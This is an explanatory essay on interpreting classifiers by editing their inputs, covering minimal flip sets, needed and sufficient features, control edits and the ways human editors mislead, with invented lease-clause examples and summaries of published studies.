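*RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for medical records that works with a model predicting whether a patient will develop heart failure. Users can add or remove diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions, or move a visit to another date, and the tool then draws the new risk over the old one. They can edit in a separate window, which preserves the original record, or in the main view, which overwrites it. The separate window is safer for a session, because users need the original to undo their changes.

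The model must not change during an editing session. In a worked example, a fictional analyst removes injuries and related medication from a patient's record and moves some visits closer together. The predicted risk rises from 0.076 to 0.600. But the analyst also tells the tool to give more weight to high blood pressure and three other items, which retrains the model, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from the edits.

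DECODE has no editor and showed experts 20 fixed examples of text that activated each internal component. One expert who tried it wanted to type in new text and see whether the component became active, because the fixed examples left some questions unanswered. This is the same idea as instance perturbation, except that the expert would watch for a change in a component's activity instead of a label.

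### A log sheet for one edit

This invented entry uses the tenancy clause again, this time with a classifier built on a language model. A label needs at least four of five votes to count.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original instance | "The tenant shall pay the rent by the first of each month." |
| Reason for choosing it | Closest to the centre of its group |
| Model and settings | Version 3, temperature 0, prompt unchanged since the start of the session |
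| Expert's label for the original | Obligation (written down before seeing the classifier's) |
| Classifier's label for the original | Obligation, 5 of 5 |
| Edit | Number 3 of at most 10, starting from the original: replace "shall" with "is required to" |
| Expert's label for the edited version | Obligation |
| Expert's prediction for the classifier | Obligation |
| Classifier's label for the edited version | Permission, 4 of 5; second set of runs, 5 of 5 |
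| Shown to the expert | Label only, after the prediction |
| Result | Only the model flips |
| Undoing the change | Restoring "shall" gives obligation, 5 of 5 |
| Second lawyer's check | Realistic; obligation; no other change in meaning |
| Expert's comment | "Is required to" binds the tenant just as firmly as "shall". |
| Next edits to try | "must", "has to" |

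## How to work out from a flip which features mattered

The log sheet entry shows that a classifier gives two nearly identical clauses different labels. A data scientist usually wants to conclude more, for example that the classifier needs the word "shall" or that the rest of the clause doesn't affect the label. Whether the flip supports such a conclusion depends on what else the clause contained and which other edits the expert tried.

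This is easiest to see with an invented classifier that is simple enough to check by hand. It looks for three features in a contract clause and computes a score:

z = −1.5 + 2a + b + c

Here a is 1 if the clause contains "shall" and 0 if it doesn't, b is 1 if the clause states a deadline, and c is 1 if it has a template header such as "Standard Lease, Form 12". The classifier labels the clause an obligation when z is at least 0 and a permission otherwise. It also outputs a probability that the clause is an obligation, 1/(1 + e^−z), which is 50% when z is 0. The header is irrelevant to a lawyer, but suppose most clauses with it in the training data happened to be obligations.

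The example clause is "Standard Lease, Form 12: The tenant shall pay the rent by the first of each month." Removing its features in every possible combination gives these results:

| Features left in the clause | z | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shall", deadline, header | 2.5 | 92% | Obligation |
| "shall", deadline | 1.5 | 82% | Obligation |
| "shall", header | 1.5 | 82% | Obligation |
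| "shall" | 0.5 | 62% | Obligation |
| deadline, header | 0.5 | 62% | Obligation |
| deadline | −0.5 | 38% | Permission |
| header | −0.5 | 38% | Permission |
| none | −1.5 | 18% | Permission |

To remove "shall" without breaking the grammar, the lawyer can write "The tenant pays the rent". No single removal changes the label.

### The definition of a minimal flip set

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a minimal flip set formally, though they call it a counterfactual explanation. Let C(I) be the label of instance I, let E be a set of features, and let I′(E) be the instance after every feature in E has its replacement value. Then E is a minimal flip set if

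C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I), and

C(I′(E′)) = C(I) for every smaller set E′ inside E.

The first condition requires the changes to flip the label, and the second rules out unnecessary changes. Two sets meet both conditions for the example clause: {"shall", deadline} and {"shall", header}. Removing all three features also flips the label, but that set isn't minimal because either the deadline or the header could have stayed.

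The second condition is stricter than undoing the changes one at a time, which is what an expert does in a session. For this classifier the two tests always give the same result, because every removal lowers the score. They can give different results when changes cancel each other out. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) describes a classifier that answers yes if X, Y and Z are all true, or if Z is true and the other two are false. Starting with all three true, changing X or Y alone flips the answer to no, but changing both changes it back to yes.

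English has the same pattern. "Our server was kind" becomes negative if the critic inserts "not" or replaces "kind" with "unkind". Making both changes gives "Our server was not unkind", which is positive again. A critic who tried only the combination would see no flip and might dismiss both words. Experts therefore need to test changes separately as well as together.

### Needed features and sufficient features

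A feature is needed in an instance if changing it alone can flip the label. It is sufficient if keeping it preserves the label however the other features change. In the example clause, no feature is needed. "Shall" is sufficient, because the clause remains an obligation without the deadline and the header. The deadline and the header are sufficient together, but not separately.

These two properties are easy to confuse when describing a result. "The classifier relies on 'shall'" could mean that removing the word would change the label, which is false here, or that the word is enough to produce the label, which is true.

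Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that all the minimal flip sets of an instance determine its minimal sufficient sets, and the reverse. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every flip set. Otherwise, changing every feature in one flip set would flip the label without touching the sufficient set. In the example, "shall" is in both flip sets, so it is sufficient alone. The deadline is in one flip set and the header is in the other, so together they are also sufficient.

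This saves runs, but it requires a complete list of flip sets. If the lawyer had found only {"shall", deadline}, the same reasoning would wrongly imply that a deadline alone is sufficient. A clause with only a deadline scores −0.5, and the classifier labels it a permission.

The theorem also implies that a feature belongs to some minimal flip set exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) calls such features relevant, and calls a feature necessary only if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. One of its examples has four features, and any two of the first three guarantee the label. Those three are relevant, the fourth is irrelevant, and none is necessary. The header in the lease is relevant in this sense, even though removing it alone leaves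 the label unchanged.

### How a spurious feature stays hidden

Suppose a lawyer edits the example clause. Replacing "shall pay" with "pays" doesn't change the label, and neither does deleting the deadline. Making both changes flips the label from obligation to permission, and undoing either one flips it back. The two features are therefore a minimal flip set, and both make legal sense. If the session stops there, the lawyer will correctly report that the classifier relies on "shall" and on deadlines, but the report will omit the only feature the classifier uses that it shouldn't.

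*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) examines a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance-exam score and race. An algorithm searched for the smallest change to each student's data that would produce an average predicted grade. For black students, the change included switching their race to white. For white students, the algorithm left race unchanged, although it used the same network. According to the paper, a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

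To find out that the header matters, the lawyer can keep the deadline and look for a different flip. Replacing "shall pay" and deleting the header changes the label to permission. If the lawyer instead keeps "shall" and changes everything else, the label stays the same, which suggests that "shall" is sufficient. Each search takes only a few runs, but the first works only if the lawyer thinks of deleting the header. A lawyer who is sure that the header is irrelevant has little reason to try, so the data scientist should ask for a few edits to parts of the clause that the lawyer considers unimportant.

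Another option is to test a different clause: "Standard Lease, Form 12: The tenant is required to pay the rent by the first of each month." This clause lacks "shall", so its score is only 0.5. Deleting the header lowers the score to −0.5 and changes the label to permission. The header contributes one point in both clauses, but in the first, "shall" kept the score above zero when the header was deleted. Two features are redundant when deleting either one leaves the label unchanged, so testing them one at a time produces no flips.

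The header also affects what the lawyer can learn about other words. The tenancy clause in the log sheet had no header, so this classifier would give it a score of 1.5. Replacing "shall" with "is required to" lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the label, as in the log. With the header, the same replacement lowers the score only to 0.5, so the label stays at obligation. A data scientist who tested only clauses with the header might wrongly conclude that the classifier recognizes "is required to" as binding.

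### What the score shows before the label changes

If a classifier outputs a probability, an expert can see that all three features matter without a flip. Removing "shall" from the example clause lowers the probability of an obligation from 92% to 62%. Removing either the deadline or the header lowers it to 82%. Three runs are enough to show that the header has some effect.

The score z, if available, is better than the probability for comparing edits, because probabilities are compressed near 0% and 100%. Removing "shall" always lowers z by 2, but it lowers the probability by 30 percentage points in the full clause and by 44 in the clause without the header. If a classifier outputs only the probability p, and computes it as this one does, the data scientist can recover z as ln(p/(1 − p)).

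Scores can also reveal an interaction, meaning that one feature's effect on the score depends on another feature. The test is to compare the effect of a joint change with the sum of the separate effects. Removing "shall" lowers z by 2, removing the header lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3, so these features don't interact in the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example of features that do:

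score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the decision is yes if the score is at least 1. With all three present, the score is 22. Removing A₁ lowers it by 11 and removing A₃ lowers it by 20, but removing both lowers it by 21 rather than 31.

Removing A₃ lowers the score from 22 to 2, but the answer is still yes. The only minimal flip set is {A₁, A₂}, so A₃ is irrelevant to this decision despite having the largest effect on the score. A report should therefore specify whether an edit changed the label or only the score. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations, raise the same issue when calculated from scores.

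*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency using scores alone. A set of features is sufficient if the average score stays close to the original when the other features take random values. A set is necessary if giving its features random values brings the average close to what the model outputs for random inputs in general. The paper shows that looking for a small set with only one of these properties can miss important features. In the lease example, "shall" is sufficient for the label, so someone looking only for the smallest sufficient set would miss the header.

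A different threshold can also change which features are needed. Suppose the firm now requires a score of at least 1 (a probability of about 73%) before the classifier labels a clause an obligation. The minimal flip sets for the example clause become {"shall"} and {deadline, header}. "Shall" is now needed, although the formula for the score is unchanged.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated lending system built with data from Lending Club, a platform for loans between individuals. For one rejected applicant, they considered only the size of the loan and the applicant's income. Changing either one alone would have led to approval, but when they made the threshold 2.5 percentage points stricter, both had to change. The log should therefore record the threshold along with the model version.

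### The smallest change depends on the measure

P1 asked lawyers for minimal changes, but there are several ways to measure the size of a change. The example clause has two minimal flip sets of two features each, so they tie if the lawyer counts features. If the lawyer counts deleted words, removing the header is the smaller change, because "Standard Lease, Form 12" has four words and "by the first of each month" has six.

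Researchers working with numbers often use ordinary straight-line distance. For a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum plus a constant, the shortest route to the decision boundary meets it at a right angle. *DeepFool* (2015) uses this fact to find small changes that fool neural networks. If w is the list of weights, the required change is

−(z / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Every feature therefore moves in proportion to its weight. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) derives the same result for the closest counterfactual.

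In the lease, the weights are 2, 1 and 1, so ‖w‖² is 6. With z at 2.5, the value for "shall" has to fall by 0.83, and the values for the deadline and the header by 0.42 each. These changes correctly show that "shall" has twice the weight of the others, but a lawyer can't delete 42% of a header. This method also changes every feature with a nonzero weight, so knowing that a feature changed tells us little about its importance.

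Adding up the absolute changes favours changing fewer features. If features could take values between 0 and 1, the smallest total would be 1.5, from removing "shall" completely and half of either the deadline or the header. Counting edits favours fewer features even more strongly and ignores how much each one changes. This suits words because they are either present or absent.

The choice of distance measure had a large effect in the law-school example. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a below-average prediction. With straight-line distance on the raw numbers, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction was a white student with an exam score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, well above the top of the usual four-point scale. When the researchers adjusted for how widely each feature varied, the grade average was 3.4 and the exam score 33.4. When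 they instead summed the absolute changes, with the same kind of adjustment, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score was 33.5. Someone using these results to judge how much grades mattered to the network could reach opposite conclusions, depending on the measure.

When inputs mix numbers and categories, comparing the size of edits requires a way to weigh a change in a number against a change of category. *EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues, 2019) penalizes changes to numbers according to the distance they move and gives each changed category a fixed penalty. The researchers found that setting the relative size of these penalties was the main difficulty. In a session, the expert makes this choice informally whenever they decide that one edit is smaller than another.

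Even when experts simply count changes, a flip can be minimal without being the shortest. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) distinguishes flips with the fewest changes from flips with no unnecessary changes. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives an example in which a classifier predicts that a patient, Lara, has a disease. She has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Removing the diabetes flips the prediction. Changing both her weight and her blood type can also flip it, though changing only one of them cannot. An expert who stopped at the shortest flip would not learn that weight and blood type also matter.

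### A replacement makes two changes at once

As when "rude" replaced "kind", a change from "shall" to "may" could flip the label by removing one cue or by adding another. Suppose the lease classifier has one more term, which subtracts 3 from the score if the clause contains "may". With the deadline and header in place, the results are:

| Wording | z | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "shall pay" | 2.5 | Obligation |
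| "pays" | 0.5 | Obligation |
| "may pay" | −2.5 | Permission |
| "shall pay", with "and may do so by bank transfer" added at the end | −0.5 | Permission |

Adding "may" flips the label even when "shall" stays in the clause, while removing "shall" alone does not. A lawyer who tried only "may pay" would probably attribute the flip to the loss of "shall". To separate the two effects, the lawyer needs a neutral wording and, where possible, an edit that adds the new word without removing the old one. The addition here includes other words too, so with a real classifier the lawyer should also try adding "by bank transfer" without "may".

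Lara's case has the same complication. Her weight has two other possible values and her blood type has three, so there are six ways to change both features. Only three of them flip the prediction under the rules Darwiche gives. For example, the prediction flips if she is underweight with type O, but not if she is underweight with type AB. Reporting that "changing weight and blood type flips the label" is therefore incomplete without the new values.

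In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) separate cases where every replacement flips the label from cases where only some do. In their example, a classifier uses the temperature and a friend's favourite activity to suggest an outing. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, it suggests the mountains, and any other temperature changes the suggestion. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. Changing the activity to skiing changes the suggestion to the mountains, but changing it to climbing does not. They found that nearly all existing methods for generating counterfactuals show only that one replacement flips the label. A single edit by an expert has the same limitation.

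Trying several replacements for a feature is more informative than trying one. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary a feature is by the share of changes to that feature alone that flip the label. To measure sufficiency, it keeps the feature fixed and changes the others. If a lawyer replaces "shall" with "must", "will", "is required to", "may" and "can", and only the last two flip the label, the necessity of "shall" is two out of five. This number depends on which replacements the lawyer chose, so the report should list them.

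The same applies to replacement values for numbers. One rejected applicant in the lending example had asked for $28,000, about $16,000 more than the average loan. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced features with their averages, they found six minimal flip sets, one of which was the loan amount alone. They then used the values expected for similar applicants whom the system approved. The loan was only $123 larger than expected, and the only flip set left was the applicant's income, which was $32,568 lower than expected. The first choice compares the applicant with the average borrower and the second with similar applicants who were approved, and neither is wrong.

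### Control edits

A control edit is an edit of the same type and size as the test edit, made to a part of the instance that the expert considers irrelevant to the label. It helps detect flips that almost any edit would have caused. If the test edit replaces "shall" with "may", the control could replace "rent" with "fee". If the test edit deletes a six-word deadline, the control should delete about six words elsewhere without making the clause ungrammatical.

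If the change to "may" flips 16 out of 20 clauses and the controls flip 2, the lawyer has good reason to think that the particular words matter. If the controls flip 13, many of the 16 flips may only be due to the classifier being unstable. The lawyer should choose the controls before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to keep only the ones that had no effect.

A control that flips the label can also reveal a spurious feature that the classifier relies on. For example, deleting the four-word template header would be a natural control for another four-word deletion, but it flips the label of the clause that says "is required to". The next step is to repeat the header deletion on other clauses. An unstable classifier will probably react to different controls in different clauses, whereas deleting a spurious feature should flip the label, or at least lower the score, wherever the feature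 appears.

### From one clause to many

A flip in one clause cannot show that the classifier relies on a feature in general. The strictest general claim would be that the classifier never gives a label without that feature. Amgoud and Cooper call such a feature a global necessary reason, and give hot weather as an example for a trip to the beach. "Shall" is not a global necessary reason for the obligation label, because a deadline and a header can produce that label without it. Few text classifiers are likely to have global necessary reasons, since there are usually several ways to say the same thing. It is more useful to report how often each feature appears in a minimal flip set.

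Suppose the lawyer examines 20 clauses that the original three-feature classifier labels as obligations:

| Features present | Number of clauses | Minimal flip sets |
|---|---|---|
| "shall", deadline, header | 12 | {"shall", deadline} and {"shall", header} |
| "shall", deadline | 2 | {"shall"} |
| "shall", header | 2 | {"shall"} |
| "shall" | 1 | {"shall"} |
| deadline, header | 3 | {deadline} and {header} |

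If the lawyer tests only single deletions, removing "shall" flips 5 of the 20 clauses and removing the header flips 3. With a full search, "shall" appears in a minimal flip set for 17 clauses and the header for 15. If the lawyer stops searching after finding {"shall", deadline} in each of the first 12 clauses, the header's count falls from 15 to 3. The report should give both the single-deletion and flip-set counts, explain how thoroughly the lawyer searched, and say how many clauses contained each feature. The header, for example, appeared in a flip set for 15 of the 17 clauses that contained it.

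These counts depend on the sample. A firm that rarely uses the template would see the header in fewer flip sets, even with the same classifier. Similar-looking instances can also have very different flip sets. In the lending example, an automated attribution method ranked the loan amount as the most important feature for two rejected applicants. One had six minimal flip sets and the other had fifteen, but the only set they shared was the loan amount alone.

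Software can look for patterns across much larger samples. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) calculated the shortest move from each input to the decision boundary, then used principal component analysis to find the directions that accounted for most of these moves. They warn that changing features one at a time can mislead when the features are correlated. For example, *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2020) notes that changing income while holding net worth constant, or the reverse, may not be very meaningful. Lease features can be correlated too, for instance if every clause with the header also uses the template's standard wording. Deleting only the header would then create a clause unlike any in the training data, so the lawyer should also test versions in which both the header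 and the standard wording change.

The later paper also suggests a way to test a single feature in a model that evaluates loan applications. The researchers would pair each applicant with an otherwise identical one of the opposite gender, then look for patterns among the pairs whose labels differ. Once the lawyer has identified the header, a data scientist could test it the same way, by deleting it from every clause that has it and adding it to every clause that doesn't. In the sample of 20, deleting the header would flip only 3 of the 17 clauses that have it but lower the score of all 17 by one point.

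## How people's edits can mislead

The way people edit inputs can distort a list of flip sets. Most of the evidence comes from students and crowd workers rather than specialists, and many of them were trying to change the correct label or never saw the model's output. Their mistakes are probably a good guide to what can go wrong in a session, but not to how often it would go wrong with a lawyer or a doctor.

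### Changing too much

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make small edits when they try to correct a classifier. They trained a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it labelled 98.9% of the test images correctly. From the 107 it got wrong, they chose 50 at random. 42 computer science students edited all 50 by drawing and erasing with a cursor. The screen showed the network's answer and the correct one, for instance 3 and 5. The researchers asked half the students to make changes that would help the network label the image correctly, and the other half to make "the smallest possible changes needed".

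Four algorithms edited the same images as the students. Three of them search for small changes, and all three changed the pixels less than the students did. The students made smaller edits when asked for the smallest possible changes, but these were still larger than the three algorithms' edits. The fourth, Revise, redraws the image with a generative model. Its changes were larger than the students' on one measure of distance and about the same on another.

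The students also went well past the decision boundary: when asked to repair a bad 5, they tended to draw a good one. Delaney and colleagues ran the network many times with random parts of it switched off and averaged its confidence in the correct digit. The average was 0.94 for the students' images and 0.62 for those from Min-Edit, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that flips the label.

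Before making these comparisons, the researchers averaged the students' versions of each image. Averaging can't have made the edits look larger, because the average image is never further from the original than the separate images are on average. It may have raised the confidence score by smoothing out individual students' odd strokes.

A bigger reason for caution is that the students never saw how the network classified their edited inputs, so they couldn't tell when they had changed enough. An expert who sees the label after every change can stop as soon as it flips, which should reduce the problem, though this experiment can't show by how much.

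Counting changed pixels also overstates how much people edit. In a pilot with five students and 30 rough sketches, the students added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had mistaken for a mushroom. The blades changed many pixels but only one feature of the picture. The algorithms that found an answer changed a few pixels in ways a person could hardly see, which would leave an expert with nothing to discuss.

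People seem to edit text more sparingly than software does. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and automated edits to messages in two datasets, one on sexism and one on hate speech. The human editors, who were trying to change the correct label, changed an average of 2.4 tokens (roughly, words) per message in the sexism dataset and 6.7 in the hate speech dataset. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, changed 11.6 and 14.5. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) found that the film-review edits collected by Kaushik and colleagues were also slightly smaller than those of an automatic editor called MiCE.

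During a session, the score usually shows when an edit is larger than necessary. If a lawyer's edit takes a clause from a 95% probability of being an obligation to 4%, the lawyer has probably changed too much, and undoing the changes one at a time will show which ones were needed to flip the label. But undoing changes can't show how much the words the lawyer never touched matter. The students in Delaney and colleagues' study added pixels more often than they erased them, and an expert with the same habit would learn little about which existing words the label depends on. Asking for at least one deletion per instance helps.

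### Testing only what the expert already believes

Experts have little reason to edit anything they consider irrelevant, so the log may cover only the features they already thought important. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, 10 of the 14 participants used the heartbeat editor to test their own ideas about the model, and they trusted the model more when their predictions came true. But participants mostly did not use the editor when the model's most similar training examples looked alike and had the same label, because they saw nothing to check. As a result, they could easily miss a model that gives the right label for a bad reason.

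Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, measured how much people's edits can leave out. They were trying to explain why Kaushik and colleagues' revised sentence pairs were less useful than their revised film reviews, which had made simple classifiers more robust. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that training on the revised pairs had no advantage over training on a similar number of ordinary ones.

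Joshi and He attribute this to editors changing only some of the features that matter. In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second sentence, "The two children near the lady are eating something," follows from the first. An editor could make it a contradiction by changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, "two" appears equally often under both labels, and the model learns to ignore numbers. Edited data teaches a model to ignore spurious words by the same process, which also affects relevant words that nobody edited.

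They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. Suppose the relevant features form two groups, and editors change only the first. Let *s* be the first group's share of the total signal, meaning the squared length of its part of the average feature values when the total is 1. Training on the edited data then gives a larger error than training without it whenever

s < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

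Edits could therefore cover three-quarters of the relevant features and still make this model worse. The figure depends on the proof's assumptions, including that the spurious features are as informative in training as the relevant ones.

To see whether this happens with real edits, Joshi and He sorted the revised sentence pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, on 700 original pairs and 700 pairs revised with a single type of edit, and for comparison on 1,400 unedited pairs. The table gives its average accuracy over five runs on pairs with each of four types of edit.

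| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions helped with other insertions, but accuracy on negation was 14 points lower than after training on ordinary pairs. Training on phrase replacements helped most with other types of edit, probably because the category is broad and overlaps with the others. The pattern was weaker in a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions. Training on word replacements there improved accuracy on all five types of edit the researchers tested, so a narrow set of edits isn't always harmful.

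When Joshi and He kept the total at 1,400 pairs but included more types of edit, accuracy improved on sentence pairs from a different collection. Collecting more revised pairs helped less, and beyond about 2,000 training examples the ordinary pairs gave better results. The editors' changes also made words such as "not" appear with contradictions even more often than in the original data. On a test where "not" appeared without a contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% after training on the revised data and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs.

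Sen and colleagues' later results are more favourable to human edits. Training on those edits gave the best results on hate speech from new sources. For sexism, a mixture of human and automated edits worked best. This fits Joshi and He's argument if different editors tend to change different things.

An editing session doesn't retrain the classifier, so these accuracy figures don't apply directly to one. But they suggest that an expert who favours one kind of edit will miss a lot. If nearly every entry in a lawyer's log replaces one verb with another, the data scientist can ask for other kinds of edit, such as changing a number, adding an exception or rewriting a whole phrase. If the expert predicted every result correctly, that is another reason to vary the edits, because the expert may have tested only the safest guesses.

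Real examples with the opposite label can also suggest new edits. Dixit and colleagues had people edit 200 sentence pairs with and without such examples, which a search program had found. The edits made with examples shared much less wording with the originals, which the researchers interpreted as greater diversity. But those edits were also larger, with an average distance of 0.77 instead of 0.48, and larger edits would share less wording anyway. A lawyer who borrows a phrase from a real permission will therefore probably have more changes to undo.

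### Different experts make different edits

People who agree on a label often disagree about the reasons for it. In *Explaining Why* (2022), Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues asked 332 people to label ten film reviews as positive or negative and mark the words that supported their choice. The participants almost always agreed on the label, but their agreement on the words was only about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was this low even among people with the same instructions and the same screen.

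Some of this disagreement was about how much to mark. People who could drag the cursor across a phrase tended to choose "worst movie I have seen", while those who had to click each word tended to choose "worst movie". When the instructions asked for words rather than "words and phrases", they often chose only "worst". The typical participant marked about 12% of the text with dragging and about 5% without. People also disagreed about whether indirect or ambiguous remarks counted.

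Editors also differ in where they make changes. Kaushik and colleagues had two people revise each film review, then divided the number of positions that both editors changed by the number that at least one changed. If each editor changed five words and two of those words were the same, the overlap would be two out of eight, or 25%. The average overlap was 25.5%. It was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for those with more than 300.

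Two editors can both be right even when their edits overlap little. A long review that praises the acting, the script and the music can become negative in many ways, and a classifier may have several minimal flip sets for it. Reporting one expert's flip set as the only explanation would be a mistake.

If time allows, two experts should edit a few of the same instances separately, and the data scientist should run both sets of edits. A feature that only one expert found still counts, since the model's response doesn't depend on how many people thought of the edit. The experts should agree beforehand on whether replacing a phrase is one change or several. Otherwise they may report flip sets of different sizes for the same edit.

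### Flips that depend on a quirk

Seeing the model's response helps an expert stop in time, but it also makes it easier to hunt for strange words that happen to flip the label. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) asked 43 crowd workers to make a RoBERTa classifier mislabel film reviews by replacing single words, without changing a review's meaning or breaking its grammar. After each attempt, the screen showed how the prediction had changed and coloured the words by their influence on the model.

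The workers flipped the label in about half of the reviews. In one, they changed "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" and "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the simplest movies". The classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive, but people who rated the edited review still considered it clearly negative.

Often, though, the workers changed more than they meant to. Independent raters found that only 58% of the edits that flipped the label kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four automated methods. But the workers needed far fewer attempts, about 11 for a successful edit that kept the sentiment, while the automated methods needed hundreds or thousands.

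These workers were trying to fool the model, whereas an expert in a session is trying to understand it. But an expert who has tried eight times to flip the prediction and failed is in a similar position. They may find a flip that depends on an odd word, or persuade themselves that an edit left the correct label unchanged when it didn't. In the second case, the log would record a correct prediction as an error. A second expert who labels the edited text without seeing the original can catch this.

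The data scientist can check whether a flip is a quirk by making the same replacement in other instances. If changing "dullest" to "simplest" flips only one review out of 20, that flip may still be a fault worth fixing, but it is weak evidence of what the classifier usually relies on. If the change flips 12, the classifier probably treats "simplest" as praise, or at least depends heavily on "dullest".

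### Edits that make the input unrealistic

An edit can keep the label correct but make the text unnatural. In Mozes and colleagues' data, which included human and automated edits, texts with more replaced words tended to seem less natural, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). The human editors were told to keep the text natural, but for successful edits, the researchers found no clear difference in naturalness between the human versions and those from any of the automated methods.

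Making the smallest possible edit doesn't solve this, because it can leave an instance halfway between two categories. The students in Delaney and colleagues' study changed more pixels than Min-Edit did, but their digits looked much more like ordinary examples of the correct digit. Changing "shall" to "may" in a lease might mean that a sentence about penalties for late payment no longer makes much sense. The lawyer may need to change that sentence too, then test the second change separately to see whether it helped change the classifier's label.

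Whoever judges the edited texts should also see some unedited ones, without knowing which are which. A lawyer who sees only edited clauses might blame the editor for awkward wording that is common in real leases. Mozes and colleagues collected ratings for the original reviews as well as the edited ones, and the ratings for the originals varied widely because real reviews are often badly written.

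### Explanations invented afterwards

People can easily think of a reason once the label has flipped. In the heartbeat study, the model labelled one beat "ventricular ectopic", meaning an extra beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. A doctor thought that the label depended on the beat's narrowness and that stretching the beat would make the model label it normal. Stretching it did shift the model's output towards normal, and the doctor became more confident in the original label.

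But ventricular ectopic beats are typically broad, as another participant pointed out. If the model rates a beat as more normal when it is stretched, it may be using width in the wrong way, so the result should probably have made the doctor less confident. Correctly predicting the model's behaviour did not show that the doctor's medical explanation was right.

Other participants couldn't explain why an edit that they expected to push a beat towards an abnormal category moved the model's output towards normal instead. The likely reason was that 89% of the beats in the training data were normal and some abnormal types were rare, at 2.7% and 0.8%. The participants didn't think of this during the study, but they understood it when the researchers explained it afterwards. A data scientist can prevent some false explanations by telling the expert at the start how common each label was in training.

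Being able to edit heartbeats didn't noticeably help participants recognize the model's mistakes. They agreed with its wrong predictions 73% of the time when they saw the important parts of the heartbeat highlighted, 48% when they instead saw similar heartbeats from the training data, and 50% when they had both the similar heartbeats and the editor. Each participant saw only four wrong predictions under each condition, so the study could have missed a small benefit from editing.

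A better test of an explanation is to try an edit for which a rival explanation predicts a different result. Suppose a classifier changes a clause's label from obligation to permission when a lawyer replaces "shall pay" with "is required to pay". The lawyer thinks the label changed because "shall" was removed, while the data scientist suspects it changed because "required to" was added. They can try "shall be required to pay", which contains both. If the label stays at obligation, the lawyer's explanation looks better, and if it changes to permission, the data scientist's does. As with any edit, they should write down their predictions first.

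## What the method costs and what it yields

Every check on an edit, from undoing changes to testing a rival explanation, takes more of the expert's time. The closest available measure of that time comes from the evaluation of Ziva, in which Park and colleagues compared editing with four other ways to justify a label. The participants were laypeople judging restaurant reviews, and they had no classifier whose label they could flip. The results therefore show roughly how long an edit takes, but they are much weaker evidence of what P1's lawyers achieved.

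### How long an edit takes

Besides editing a review until its label no longer fit, participants could highlight the words that justified the label or shorten the review to the part that justified it. Two more methods used concepts, such as "food is tasty", that participants had created by sorting reviews into groups. In concept highlighting, they assigned each highlight to a concept. In concept annotation, they also marked which words named the topic ("cake") and which described it ("moist").

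Twelve people who knew little or nothing about machine learning took part in a lab study. Each used two methods, on five reviews per method, so only three to five people tried each method. Seven data scientists later ranked the methods by usefulness, giving five points to their favourite and one to the method they ranked last.

| Method | Average time per review | Standard deviation | Data scientists' points |
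|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 39.2 s | 20.7 s | 12.5 |
| Shortening | 106.6 s | 86.8 s | 17.5 |
| Perturbation | 107.2 s | 48.0 s | 22.5 |
| Concept highlighting | 36.8 s | 14.0 s | 22.5 |
| Concept annotation | 81.9 s | 40.5 s | 30 |

Perturbation took 2.7 times as long as highlighting, though this ratio is rough because there were so few participants. They called the perturbation task straightforward but said they had to understand the whole review to do it, whereas someone highlighting can often stop at a word like "terrible" or "delicious".

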